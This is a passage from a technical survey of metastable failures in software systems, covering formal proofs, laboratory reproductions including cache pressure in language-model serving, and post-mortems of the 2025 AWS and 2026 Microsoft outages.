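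This bears on the claim that tests of the parts and their interfaces predict the behaviour of the whole. Engineers can look for arrows one pair at a time, and a *model checker*, a program that explores the possible states of a model, can automate much of the search. A hundred services have at most 9,900 ordered pairs, but if each service has only ten states, the system has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of states. A designer who finds no cycle has ruled out metastable failure in the model without examining the behaviour of the whole system. Ordinary component tests cannot do this because they do not check how a component affects neighbours that are already in trouble.

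The check is less local than it appears, because someone must first establish that the environment it assumes is compatible with the entire system. It also flags many systems that never fail, because it counts an action as destabilizing if the action fails to help in at least one state. Callers that retry against a busy server usually meet that definition. Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider the fault in the retry storm impossible to remove.

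The proof also requires that every component keep acting, and that simultaneous actions have the same result as the same actions taken one at a time in some order. If two components change a third at the same moment and their effects interfere, its potential has no clear value. A potential that counts requests must reach zero if it keeps falling, but some other quantities the definition allows can shrink forever without reaching zero. It is an open question whether every system that recovers by itself has a potential function.

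### Why the order of events decides

A fault makes failure possible, and what happens after a shock depends on the order in which the components act. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call everything that determines this order the *scheduler*, including queues, timers and the operating system. In the retry storm, the retrier resends on a fixed timer and the server takes requests in order of arrival, so retries crowd out the original requests whose answers would stop the retries.

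Serving originals before retries prevents this. With five requests per step of spare capacity, the server answers a backlog of 500 originals in 100 steps. Each answer removes a request from the retrier's list. By the time the server reaches the retries, nobody needs them and the retrier has stopped sending more. Exponentially growing backoff also works, but customers wait longer. Both remedies delay destabilizing actions while still letting the system cancel them, and give priority to stabilizing actions until every component has settled.

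Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied this pattern to the gaming platform's cluster manager, which had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent regular heartbeats, short messages showing it was still running. When a heartbeat did not arrive in time, the manager ordered that server to sleep and an idle one to wake up. Then some servers crashed, and the rest became too busy to send heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep almost at once, but waking a replacement took longer because it could involve setting up a virtual machine. Meanwhile, even fewer servers carried the load, and they missed heartbeats too. The oscillation continued after the crashed servers had recovered, and nothing in the code of the servers or the manager revealed the cause.

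The redesigned manager wakes a replacement before it orders the silent server to sleep, and it delays that order. If no idle server is available, it leaves the silent one running and tries again. The delay has to exceed the time a server takes to wake plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the delay must be more than 70 seconds. A delay of 61 seconds would let each replacement start running before the server it replaces goes to sleep, but it is too short if a second server falls silent nine seconds after the first. The first server would go to sleep at second 61, and the second server's replacement would not be ready until second 69.

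The proof shows that from any state the crashes leave behind, there are always enough servers starting up to cover the shortfall, and no server goes to sleep before they are active. Once the minimum number is active, they all send heartbeats and the manager stops ordering servers to sleep. The design works even if engineers don't know that busy servers miss heartbeats, which is valuable because they would probably learn that only from an outage. The proof covers every fault that temporary crashes can trigger in the model.

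It assumes that the crashed servers eventually return, that the manager's messages arrive, that orders to sleep take effect immediately, and that overload ends as soon as the minimum number of servers is active. The last assumption is optimistic, because a server with a long queue stays busy for a while after more servers become active, and it might miss another heartbeat in that time.

### Removing the fault

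Sometimes engineers can remove the cycle itself. With the empty cache, the cycle runs through the web server, which discards the overloaded database's late answers instead of caching them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose that the web server pick some of its database requests at random and never let them time out. Those answers always reach the cache eventually, so the cache keeps filling, which breaks the cycle between it and the web server. The kettle shop could do the same with a small change to its catalogue service.

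The fix helps only if customers repeat requests for items the cache holds. To show that the components are compatible, Farahbakhsh and colleagues also assume that customers send fewer requests than the database could handle alone. In their simulated failure, however, customers send 40 requests per step and the database can handle 10. The compatibility argument as written therefore does not cover demand above the database's capacity, which is the situation operators buy caches for.

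### From models to working software

The model of the cluster manager and its servers is 245 lines of Nyx, a small language that Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed for such models. Real systems run to tens of thousands of lines or more, and someone has to decide which of them matter. Nyx can help by running a model many times from random shocks and plotting where it tends to go next. For 40 servers, 1,000 runs took about three minutes and made the oscillation visible. Nyx uses recorded runs instead of the Markov-chain models that Alvaro and colleagues and others use, because those models assume that only the present state matters, while the order of requests already in a queue can decide whether a system recovers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method "a modest first step", and its plots are evidence only about the runs they contain, so any guarantee has to come from the proof.

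Proofs of this kind have taken a lot of effort. According to Metadata's *Composition and Modular Verification of TLA+ specs* (2026), the standard advice is to avoid verifying components separately, but AI systems that write proofs are now changing how much effort this takes. In Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), the best model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest targets in a collection drawn from specifications of real systems. Even when a proof takes less effort, it covers only the specification, so engineers still have to make sure that the running code matches it.

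Another approach looks for cycles in the code itself. *CSnake* (2025) describes a tool that injects faults into a running system and records which further faults each one causes. The tool then joins these observations into chains, checks roughly whether the conditions for neighbouring links can hold together, and reports a possible self-sustaining failure when a chain returns to its starting point. This resembles the pairwise check, but the lack of a reported cycle does not prove that none exists, because the tool covers only the faults and workloads that someone tried. *Animations for System Builders* (Brooker, 2026) shows that the danger extends to mature software, with load spikes pushing the widely used databases Postgres and etcd into metastable states.

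Even a complete check covers only the interactions that someone put into the model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to cool it, but a load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The two programs affected each other through the processor's temperature, which designers rarely include in software models.

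## Reproducing metastable failures in the laboratory

Experiments on running software include interactions that nobody thought to model, and they let researchers change one condition at a time to find out what keeps a failure going. An incident at Twitter that began as a routine test prompted one of these experiments.

### A load test at Twitter

Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, used internal measurements to study one of the company's core services. The service had run for several years under continuous monitoring, and engineers regularly tested it at peak load. In one test on a busy day, the load peaked at about minute 48. The queue grew sharply, and the success rate of requests began to fall. When the rate dropped below the service's target, an alert went to the operators, who started shedding load at about minute 83 and shed more from minute 106.

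Over the next twelve minutes, the load was more than 20% lower than at minute 40, before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The success rate stayed below the target until the operators restarted the service.

Huang and colleagues blame the feedback loop between queue length and garbage collection, which the spike set off. On three ordinary days, longer queues coincided with more garbage collection, even at similar loads, and more garbage collection coincided with slower responses. These correlations fit the explanation but do not prove it.

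Similar incidents happened many times at Twitter, and engineers treated whichever symptom they noticed. Some saw slow responses and sped up the services this one depended on, some saw long garbage collection and changed the memory settings, and some saw busy processors and added servers. These changes made the service less vulnerable but left the feedback loop in place.

### Three small reproductions

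To test the explanation, Huang and colleagues wrote a small Java program in which each job uses about one megabyte of memory. They stopped all processing for a chosen time while jobs kept arriving, then released the backlog at once. At high arrival rates, even a short pause left the program stuck with a long queue and heavy garbage collection. At low rates, it recovered from all but the longest pauses. Raising the memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes let it recover from longer pauses and at higher arrival rates, although it could still fail. This is better evidence of cause than the correlations because the experimenters changed the memory limit. The experiment shows that the loop can keep a program stuck, so the loop is a likely but unproven explanation for the Twitter incident.

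The second experiment ran three copies of MongoDB, a widely used database, on Amazon's cloud. Callers waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. Huang and colleagues briefly took away most of the main copy's processor time, then gave it back.

| Processor time removed | Duration | Normal load (requests a second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovers |
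| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stays failed |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovers |

In the failed run, callers sent about 20,000 requests a second, roughly three times the normal load, and only about 600 succeeded. The database had all its processor time back but did not recover within the 500-second run. This is a counterexample to recoverability, the proposition that removing the fault restores the system. A passed test can also be misleading. An engineer who tried the nine-second fault would have seen a brief dip and a full recovery, with no sign that one more second would cause a lasting outage. Huang and colleagues show one run of each setting, so chance may explain part of the difference in outcomes.

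The third experiment reproduced the empty-cache failure with a web server, a cache and a database of 34.6 million entries. Huang and colleagues triggered the failure by deleting the most popular items from the cache. At low load the system recovered even after losing the whole cache, but as the load rose, smaller losses were enough to prevent recovery. They expected such a system to recover eventually, since an occasional answer might still arrive in time to enter the cache, so they counted any run that had not recovered within an hour as a metastable failure.

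Raising the web server's timeout from one second to two let the system survive larger losses, but with a longer timeout the server also takes longer to detect requests that really have failed. At the same load, a system with a normal hit rate of 95% was harder to bring down than one with 80%, because a few very popular items accounted for most of its requests and reloading them restored most of the benefit. But the higher hit rate also let the system carry much more traffic, and it was vulnerable over a much wider range of loads.

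### Removing the loop

These experiments varied the trigger and the conditions around it. A more direct test of the cause keeps the trigger the same and removes whatever is thought to sustain the failure. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a system that serves AI agents.

An agent works through a task in a session, which is a series of calls to a language model. Each call resends the conversation so far. In the recorded coding sessions that Lu and colleagues replayed, the median call contained 25,600 tokens (short pieces of text), and about 98% of the text had been in the previous call. The server caches the processed text, so it normally processes only the new part. If the cache drops a conversation, the next call takes longer and the session stays open longer. More open sessions then compete for the same cache, which drops more conversations.

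Lu and colleagues ran a model on two graphics processors, with 3.3 new sessions arriving each minute. The system was using about a twelfth of its capacity for processing incoming text, and the metrics operators usually watch showed plenty of room. It recovered within twenty minutes after a ten-minute surge that raised arrivals by a third, but after a surge that doubled arrivals, it was still failing when the run ended more than an hour later. The median wait for the first piece of an answer rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. Of the sessions that arrived in the hour after the surge, 17 finished at an acceptable speed, compared with 138 in a run without a surge.

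Lu and colleagues then sent a burst of short sessions and compared two runs. When the burst ended, each run had about 110 open sessions, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, they terminated those 65, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let the 65 finish, which took up to 25 minutes. Ordinary sessions piled up meanwhile and kept accumulating after the last burst session had gone. By minute 90, there were 2.4 times as many as in a run without a burst.

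Ordinary sessions arrived at the same rate in both runs, and the burst stopped at the same minute. This is strong evidence that the leftover sessions started the later decline, though it comes from one model and one serving program. Like the empty-cache loop, this loop needs no retries.

In simulations, Lu and colleagues examined how far the load has to fall before such a system recovers. They ran a larger system at half the load that would overload it in steady operation, then quadrupled arrivals for ten minutes, which caused it to fail. The system recovered when arrivals fell to a tenth of the overload level but not when they fell to a fifth. An operator who turned away 60% of the usual traffic would therefore not have ended the failure.

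### From a Markov chain to a stress test

Finding these boundaries by experiment is slow, because a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run, and a service has many settings that might matter. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues say they had heard that the 2022 reproductions took "heroic work", although Isaacs was also an author of the 2022 paper. Their group, which includes engineers at Amazon Web Services, uses fast models to decide which of the slower load tests to run.

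In one example, a server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 5. Callers time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5 for half an hour. The system stays failed for that whole half hour if the queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if it can hold only 35.

During the surge, the queue grows by at least 5 requests a second. After about ten seconds it holds 50 requests, which take the server five seconds to process, and later callers begin to time out. The queue reaches its limit of 150 within half a minute, and a new request then waits fifteen seconds. When the surge ends, only 5 new requests arrive each second, but callers can send each one up to six times, which makes up to 30 attempts a second. The server refuses most of these because its queue is full, and it works on attempts whose callers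 have already given up.

A full queue of 35 takes only three and a half seconds to clear, so most requests that enter it get an answer in time. The server refuses many requests during the surge, but the ones it accepts are useful work. Once the surge ends, the server has spare capacity for the remaining retries. The safe-load formula gives the same limit in both cases, about 1.7 requests a second, because it does not account for the queue.

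Isaacs and colleagues study such a system in several steps, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

| Step | What it represents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | The most likely next change from each state | Milliseconds |
| Markov chain | Average rates of arrival, completion and retry | Seconds |
| Simulation | Each request, timeout and retry | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real servers and network software, with a dummy service | Hours |
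| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more |

A *Markov chain* is a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Here the state is the number of requests in the server's queue and the number waiting to be retried. The plot has an arrow for each state, showing which way the system is most likely to move. In the example, the arrows point towards an empty queue until about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to be retried. Beyond that, they point towards a full queue. A queue limit of 35 keeps the system from reaching that point. Engineers can redraw the plot almost instantly, so they can try many settings and simulate only the doubtful ones.

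The simulation follows individual requests, whereas the Markov chain uses averages. The emulator runs on Amazon's own infrastructure, but its service sleeps for a realistic time instead of doing any work. The emulator reproduced the lasting failure with the queue of 150, but after the surge the proportion of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the reason. This did not change the outcome in this example, but it could matter for a system close to its boundary, as the MongoDB database was when a difference of one second determined whether it recovered.

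Isaacs and colleagues write that operators find stress tests by far the most credible step, and that the results of the other steps have little practical value until a test of the real service confirms them. Their tools therefore give engineers one combination of settings and load that should make the service fail, which the engineers then try in their usual load tests.

### Predicting the time to recovery

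The same six researchers give the mathematics in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. A queue without retries either drains or keeps growing, but Alvaro and colleagues show that with retries the same system can do either. It settles quickly near an empty queue or a full one, then very rarely crosses from one to the other. They call a system metastable when crossing takes much longer than settling. A system with too much traffic is *unstable*, because it moves towards a full queue wherever it starts.

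The crossing time can be far too long to measure by simulation, but researchers can estimate it from the table of rates at which the system moves between states. Such a table has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, each of which corresponds to a speed at which the effect of the starting state fades. One eigenvalue is always zero. If a second is close to zero, the system crosses very slowly, and the expected crossing time is roughly one divided by the size of that eigenvalue.

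The predictions can be no more accurate than the rates in the table. For the server described earlier, with a load of 9.5 requests a second and a nine-second timeout, the Markov chain did not match the simulation at first. Alvaro and colleagues adjusted the chain's inputs until the two agreed, at a load of 9.43 requests a second and a timeout of 10.54 seconds. The adjusted chain approximates the simulation well, but they treat the simulation as the truth, so their agreement doesn't show that either the chain or the simulation matches a live service.

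Alvaro and colleagues also modelled a pair of servers inspired by an industrial service. The first receives one request every two seconds and passes it to the second, which can handle 2.8 a second. The second server therefore runs at about 18% of its capacity, which would worry few engineers. But callers can retry five times and the first server can retry three times, so one request could reach the second server 24 times. They calculate that it would take about ten million seconds, or nearly four months, before the system's state no longer depended on whether its queues started full or empty. The model uses an upper bound on how many requests time out, so it may exaggerate the delay, but low utilisation still does not make the system safe.

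### How far prediction reaches

Amazon's engineers use these methods to look for tipping points in control-plane services and to advise teams on settings to avoid. Alvaro and colleagues say that the models let them find and reproduce metastable behaviour in hours instead of weeks, and that three servers or fewer are enough for many industrial cases. Neither paper reports how often the warnings were correct or how many vulnerable services the models missed.

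By 2025, Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three services that depended on one another. They say larger models would take only engineering work, but someone still has to decide which services to include. Even the kettle shop has six, and if the loop runs through a service left out of the model, the modeled services can look safe. The models also leave out much of what happens inside a service. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that memory use and garbage collection can be arbitrarily complex to model, so a failure like Twitter's would be hard to simulate. The experiments and small models show convincingly that certain loops can keep a system down, but they provide little evidence about how far a failure would spread in a company with hundreds of services.

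A search that starts from existing software relies less on guessing where the loop is. The fault-injection tool in *CSnake* found 15 previously unknown self-sustaining failures in five widely used open-source systems, and developers have confirmed five and fixed two. Injecting one fault and checking whether it led to the same fault again would have missed 11 of the 15.

One of the confirmed failures was in HBase, a database that spreads its tables over many servers. In one test, a delay in assigning data to servers overloaded them and made some assignments fail. In a second, a failed assignment left the load balancer with too few usable servers. In a third, the load balancer's failure made the system repeat its assignments, which adds load. None of HBase's more than 4,000 tests met all the conditions for the full loop, so the tool had to combine these three to find it.

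The tool also raises many false alarms. Of the 121 groups of possible loops it reported, only 17 were real, including two duplicates. Many of the false alarms were cases of heavy demand that developers already knew about and accepted. The tool needs a system's code and tests, so its creators could not try it on the 2024 Amazon outage, their main example.

Two other studies from 2026 compare predictions with running systems. *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries* (Lavi, Tavori and colleagues, 2026) models the number of requests that chains and networks of services reject during overload, and measurements on a live deployment closely matched its analysis. The model is useful for planning, but it does not predict whether a system will recover after the overload.

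Lu and colleagues derived a rule for which AI-serving systems are vulnerable, based on whether the cache or the memory for generating answers runs short first. In 36 simulated systems, the rule identified all 17 in which the cache was the first limit, and wrongly flagged eight of the other 19. They also compared their simulator with 13 hardware runs that they had not used to tune it. Its predictions of useful output were within 12% of the measurements in ten runs and too high in the other three, by 33%, 37% and a factor of 2.6.

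## Post-mortems of outages that outlasted their cause: Amazon in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026

Amazon's account of its October 2025 outage and Microsoft's accounts of its November 2026 outage both describe machines that could not resume work because too much of it was waiting for them. Such accounts are weaker evidence of cause than laboratory experiments, because an operator cannot repeat an outage with one condition changed and usually changes several things at once during it. But they describe systems far larger than any that researchers have built to study these failures.

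### Amazon's empty address record

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could no longer find the database service DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trigger to DNS, the system that translates internet names into the numerical addresses of machines. Software updates DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records whenever AWS adds machines or a machine breaks.

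Two kinds of program share this job. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers that should serve each of DynamoDB's names and how much traffic each load balancer should get. The Enactors apply the plans. AWS runs three of them independently, each in a separate group of data centres, so that losing one does not stop the updates.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. It then works through the list of names, normally fast enough that the check is still valid at the end. That night, one Enactor had unusually long delays and had to retry several names. While it was still applying its plan, the Planner produced many newer ones, and a faster Enactor applied one of these to the whole list.

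The fast Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct but was now long out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just come into use, and this removed every address for that name. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

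This is a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when processes happen to act in a particular order. It requires two Enactors, so testing a single Enactor could not have revealed it. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more resilient.

Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed to continue, and by 2:25 they had restored all the DNS records. Computers that had stored the bad answer could connect again within another fifteen minutes. AWS dates the end of the outage to 2:20 that afternoon, almost twelve hours later. If removing the fault had been enough to restore the system, the outage would have lasted just under three hours.

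### Leases that expired faster than they could be renewed

Amazon's EC2 service rents virtual machines, called *instances*, to customers. A part of its control plane called DropletWorkflow Manager tracks the physical servers on which the instances run. It holds a *lease* on each server, a time-limited record that it is managing that server, and renews the lease by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB became unavailable, the checks failed, and the leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Instances already running carried on, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease.

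When DynamoDB came back at 2:25, the manager began renewing server leases across the whole region. It had so many servers to cover that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS writes that the manager entered "congestive collapse" and could make no further progress.

AWS publishes no figures for this, but invented ones show how it can happen. Suppose the manager can complete 100 leases a second and abandons any attempt after a minute. If 3,000 servers need leases and the manager works on all of them at once, it finishes in 30 seconds. If 12,000 servers need leases, the job would take two minutes, so every attempt times out halfway and the manager starts again with the same 12,000. If it received them 3,000 at a time, it could lease all of them in two minutes.

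The engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines running the manager, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the manager held leases on every server in the region. It had taken three hours to recover after DynamoDB returned, somewhat longer than the DNS repair had taken.

This outage is a counterexample to recoverability in a very large working system. The trigger was gone by 2:25, but timeouts and repeated attempts kept the manager down. The length of the original fault probably mattered too, as in the MongoDB experiment. If the fault had lasted only a few minutes, few leases would have expired, and the manager might have renewed them without trouble.

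The evidence for the loop is fairly good, because restarts and limits on incoming work should end such a collapse, and they did. It does not show how long the collapse would have lasted without intervention, or whether both measures were necessary. AWS restarted only some of the manager's machines, and comparing them with the others might have partly answered these questions, but the summary does not include that comparison.

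### Health checks that removed working machines

New instances also need network settings, which a separate program called Network Manager distributes. Changes had built up while the server manager was down, and from 5:28 they all arrived together. By 6:21 Network Manager was falling behind, so EC2 could start instances again but many of them could not yet connect to anything. Engineers reduced the load, and distribution times returned to normal at 10:36. This may have been ordinary overload, since AWS mentions a backlog but no feedback loop.

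The delay disrupted Network Load Balancer, the Amazon service that distributes traffic across customers' machines. Its health-check system put new instances into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed on healthy machines and passed when repeated a little later. The system removed machines from DNS after each failure and restored them once they passed.

All this switching increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it down. Late checks then triggered an automatic failover, which withdrew capacity from customers whose load balancers covered several groups of data centres. Some of those customers had too little capacity left for their traffic, and their users got connection errors. The gaming platform's cluster manager had likewise mishandled servers that were late to report.

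Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36. All the healthy machines then returned to service, and AWS says this step ended the errors. This is stronger evidence of cause than the manager's recovery, because the engineers changed one setting and capacity that had been working all along came back. But Network Manager was also catching up during that hour, so the improvement may have had more than one cause.

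| System | Trouble began | What engineers did | Trouble ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's DNS record | 11:48 p.m. | Restored the addresses by hand | 2:25 a.m. |
| EC2's server manager | 11:48 p.m. | Limited incoming work and restarted machines | 5:28 a.m. |
| Network Manager | 6:21 a.m. | Reduced its load | 10:36 a.m. |
| Load-balancer health checks | 5:30 a.m. | Switched off automatic failover | 9:36 a.m. |

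AWS kept limits on requests to EC2 until it was confident that the load had settled. It began to relax the limits at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m., so customers could not start instances freely until more than three hours after the last of these systems had recovered.

### How far Amazon's failure travelled

The error spread past DynamoDB's direct callers, moving from DynamoDB to the server manager, then to Network Manager and the health checks, and then to services that used the load balancers. At 7:04 a.m. failed health checks caused the termination of instances that Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand, needed internally. EC2 could not reliably supply replacements, so AWS held back Lambda jobs that could wait to keep the remaining machines available for requests that callers were waiting on.

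The data-analysis service Redshift took much longer to recover. To keep machines healthy, its automation replaces the machine under a customer's database when the machine's credentials expire. When credentials expired during the outage, the automation ordered replacements for machines that still worked. EC2 could not start the replacements, which left databases stuck in the middle of a change and unusable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly fourteen hours after the official end of the outage.

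Some errors also spread beyond the region. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers worldwide could not log in with one common type of credential, because Redshift looked up user groups through Northern Virginia. AWS describes this as a defect. The AWS customer support site moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a component holding account details returned invalid data. The site could bypass that component only when it failed to answer.

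A good deal of work continued during the outage because it did not need a new response from the failed part of Northern Virginia. Instances that were already running stayed healthy, since they depend on the server manager only when someone changes them. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although they fell behind the one in Virginia. Redshift customers outside Virginia who logged in with accounts stored in the database itself were unaffected.

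AWS (2021) describes an earlier outage in the same region that was sustained by a more familiar effect, retries. On 7 December 2021 an automated attempt to add capacity to one service caused a surge of connections from many programs on AWS's internal network. The surge overwhelmed the devices linking this network to the main one. Messages slowed down, and the programs responded with more connection attempts and retries. A fault that had gone unnoticed for years kept them from backing off adequately. The congestion also cut operators off from live monitoring data and hampered their deployment tools. They worked from logs, moved some traffic away, and took almost seven hours to clear the congestion. Running instances again survived, but customers struggled to start new ones. AWS says it disabled the scaling activity "immediately" but does not give the time, so its account does not show how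 long the congestion outlasted its trigger.

### The defect that Microsoft's tests missed

Microsoft's outage began on Thursday, 12 November 2026, and affected businesses, hospitals, police departments and schools. It was worst for Exchange Online, the company's email service. Users' devices reach Exchange Online through *gateway* servers, which accept connections and pass them on. In July, Microsoft had begun installing an update written specifically for these gateways. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed load tests and ran worldwide without problems for more than three months.

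The update contained a defect involving a *lock*, which lets only one processor core at a time use some shared data. When several cores need the data at once, the others have to wait. This is called *lock contention*, and a server with more cores can have more of them waiting. On a busy gateway, the contention used up processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on less powerful machines with fewer cores. Its laboratories also used a different mix of traffic, as Spiker (2026) notes in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*.

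Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: Teams, the company's chat and video-meeting service, had moved onto the gateways that Exchange Online used; some gateway capacity was out of service; and North American traffic was at its daily peak. In a statement four days earlier, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of its Copilot assistant, agents and platform, wrote that Teams had moved about fifteen hours before the outage and that nearly 14% of capacity was missing. A loss of 14% raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, before counting the traffic from Teams.

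Microsoft says that this combination is "within normal operating parameters" and would not have disrupted anything without the defect. In the load model's terms, the July update had lowered the safe load, and the gateways had been in a vulnerable state at busy times ever since. They ran without trouble for more than three months because the conditions had not yet coincided.

### From Chicago to Singapore

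When a gateway server stopped responding, the system redirected its traffic to healthy servers, where the extra load triggered the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. This was the same kind of cascade as with the shop's four catalogue copies, but it was global, and each server was also more fragile than its operators knew.

An outside measurement supports this part of Microsoft's account. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses data from Kentik, a network-monitoring company. Kentik combines traffic records from many broadband providers with the domain names their subscribers' devices look up, so it can tell Exchange traffic from other Microsoft traffic. Exchange traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC, and then in most US and Canadian locations within another eight minutes. The failure had reached London,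 Brazil and India by 17:52, then spread to Mexico, the US West Coast and Singapore. An hour after the start, Exchange traffic was down by 84%.

It was then almost midnight in India and nearly two in the morning in Singapore. Local demand for office email should have been low in both, so the failures there suggest that traffic was arriving from elsewhere. The measurements cannot show what happened inside the servers, but redirected traffic would produce a collapse in this order and at this speed.

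Microsoft divides its network into partitions meant to keep a regional failure within its region. According to Lamanna, the barriers between the partitions "did not stop the cascading failure" in Exchange Online. The update had gone out worldwide, so redirected traffic could meet the same defect wherever it went.

### Returning servers and waiting clients

Engineers restarted servers, but these "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic", in Lamanna's words, and failed again. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a status message from that day in which Microsoft said its actions so far had "not provided the anticipated relief". The company then isolated part of its infrastructure, restarted it and let traffic back in as a trial.

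Within an hour of the collapse, Kentik's external data showed responses from Exchange Online about 73% below the level expected for the time of day. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above their expected level, as Outlook and people's phones kept trying to reconnect.

A 68% increase is modest compared with the MongoDB experiment, in which retries roughly tripled the load. The loss of servers probably did more harm. If only a fifth of the servers are working and they receive all the traffic, each gets five times its usual share, or more than eight times with 68% more attempts. These figures are rough, because retries may not have peaked when the fewest servers were working, and a connection attempt is not a full request. They suggest why a few restarted servers were overwhelmed, as in Google's example of servers restarted one at a time.

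Lamanna explained that Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse the defect because it was several months old. Engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier state. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) describes how they took groups of servers offline, installed the update, restarted them and gradually returned them to use. The groups were large, in some cases more than half of a region. Exchange traffic began to recover in waves at around 11:20 UTC the next morning. Connection attempts jumped again as waiting devices reconnected, but this time the recovery continued.

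Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure, and most of the triggers do seem to have gone long before the recovery. The North American peak had passed, connection attempts had eased overnight, and Teams had left the shared gateways, but Exchange Online stayed down. However, the lock defect remained in the servers until engineers replaced the code, and service returned only as they did so. The outage still fits the definition of a metastable failure, which concerns the trigger rather than the defect, but it is a less clear counterexample to recoverability than Amazon's. Amazon's DNS software also still contained its race condition, but that did not help keep the server manager down once DynamoDB had come back. Microsoft's repaired servers withstood the rush of returning clients, so the lock defect was probably a necessary part of the loop. It is hard to be sure, because engineers also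 began returning servers in large groups when they made the repair, and either change could have helped.

### Eighteen hours, or twenty-four, or thirty-six

Published durations for the Microsoft outage differ by a factor of two, mostly because they measure different things. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the times from the final report. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) adds the experience of the author's own organisation, a Microsoft customer.

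| What the figure measures | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of Exchange traffic in Kentik's data | 12 Nov, 17:35 | 13 Nov, about 11:20 | 17 h 45 min |
| Loss of email at Redmond's organisation | 12 Nov, 16:20 | 13 Nov, about 10:00 | 17 h 40 min |
| Microsoft's official period of impact | 12 Nov, 16:20 | 13 Nov, 16:10 | 23 h 50 min |
| Time until Microsoft declared the incident resolved | 12 Nov, 16:20 | 14 Nov, 04:15 | 35 h 55 min |

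Microsoft's figure runs from the first mailbox problems for users in the Americas, 75 minutes before traffic collapsed, until service had recovered. Kentik's runs from the collapse in traffic until recovery began, 4 hours and 50 minutes before Microsoft's end point. These two gaps account for the whole difference between the figures. Redmond's figure matches Kentik's only by coincidence, since the period it covers starts and ends more than an hour earlier. The longest figure includes time Microsoft spent watching for further trouble and delivering delayed mail. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, found the company still doing this more than 30 hours after it had begun to investigate.

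The Kentik figure is the most useful of these for judging recoverability, because it covers the period when the system could not handle its load. The end of the backlog may have mattered more to a hospital waiting for an email.

### Why Teams escaped and Exchange did not

Lamanna said that Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office applications switched from the failing gateways to other paths into Microsoft's network, but Exchange Online had no other path. The Kentik data are consistent with this, since traffic for the other services kept to its normal daily pattern while Exchange traffic collapsed.

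Yet Microsoft's final report lists Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive among the affected services, along with Copilot and the security product Defender. The report says the outage disrupted Exchange Online and the features and services that depend on it. This is compatible with the traffic measurements, because a service can carry a normal volume of traffic while some of its features fail. Traffic measurements can miss such failures because they mainly show whether people can reach a service.

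The ability to change gateways helped cause the outage by moving Teams onto the gateways that Exchange Online used. About fifteen hours later, it let Teams recover, because Teams had an alternative path that did not depend on the failing gateways. Exchange Online's traffic could move only to other servers of the same kind, which had the same defect.

### Defects and designed behaviour

These outages only partly fit what engineers often say about cascading and metastable failures, that every part worked as designed. AWS had a race condition in its DNS software, and in 2021 its clients had a backoff fault. Microsoft had a defective lock. Without these defects, the outages would probably not have happened when they did, and better engineering of individual components could have removed each defect.

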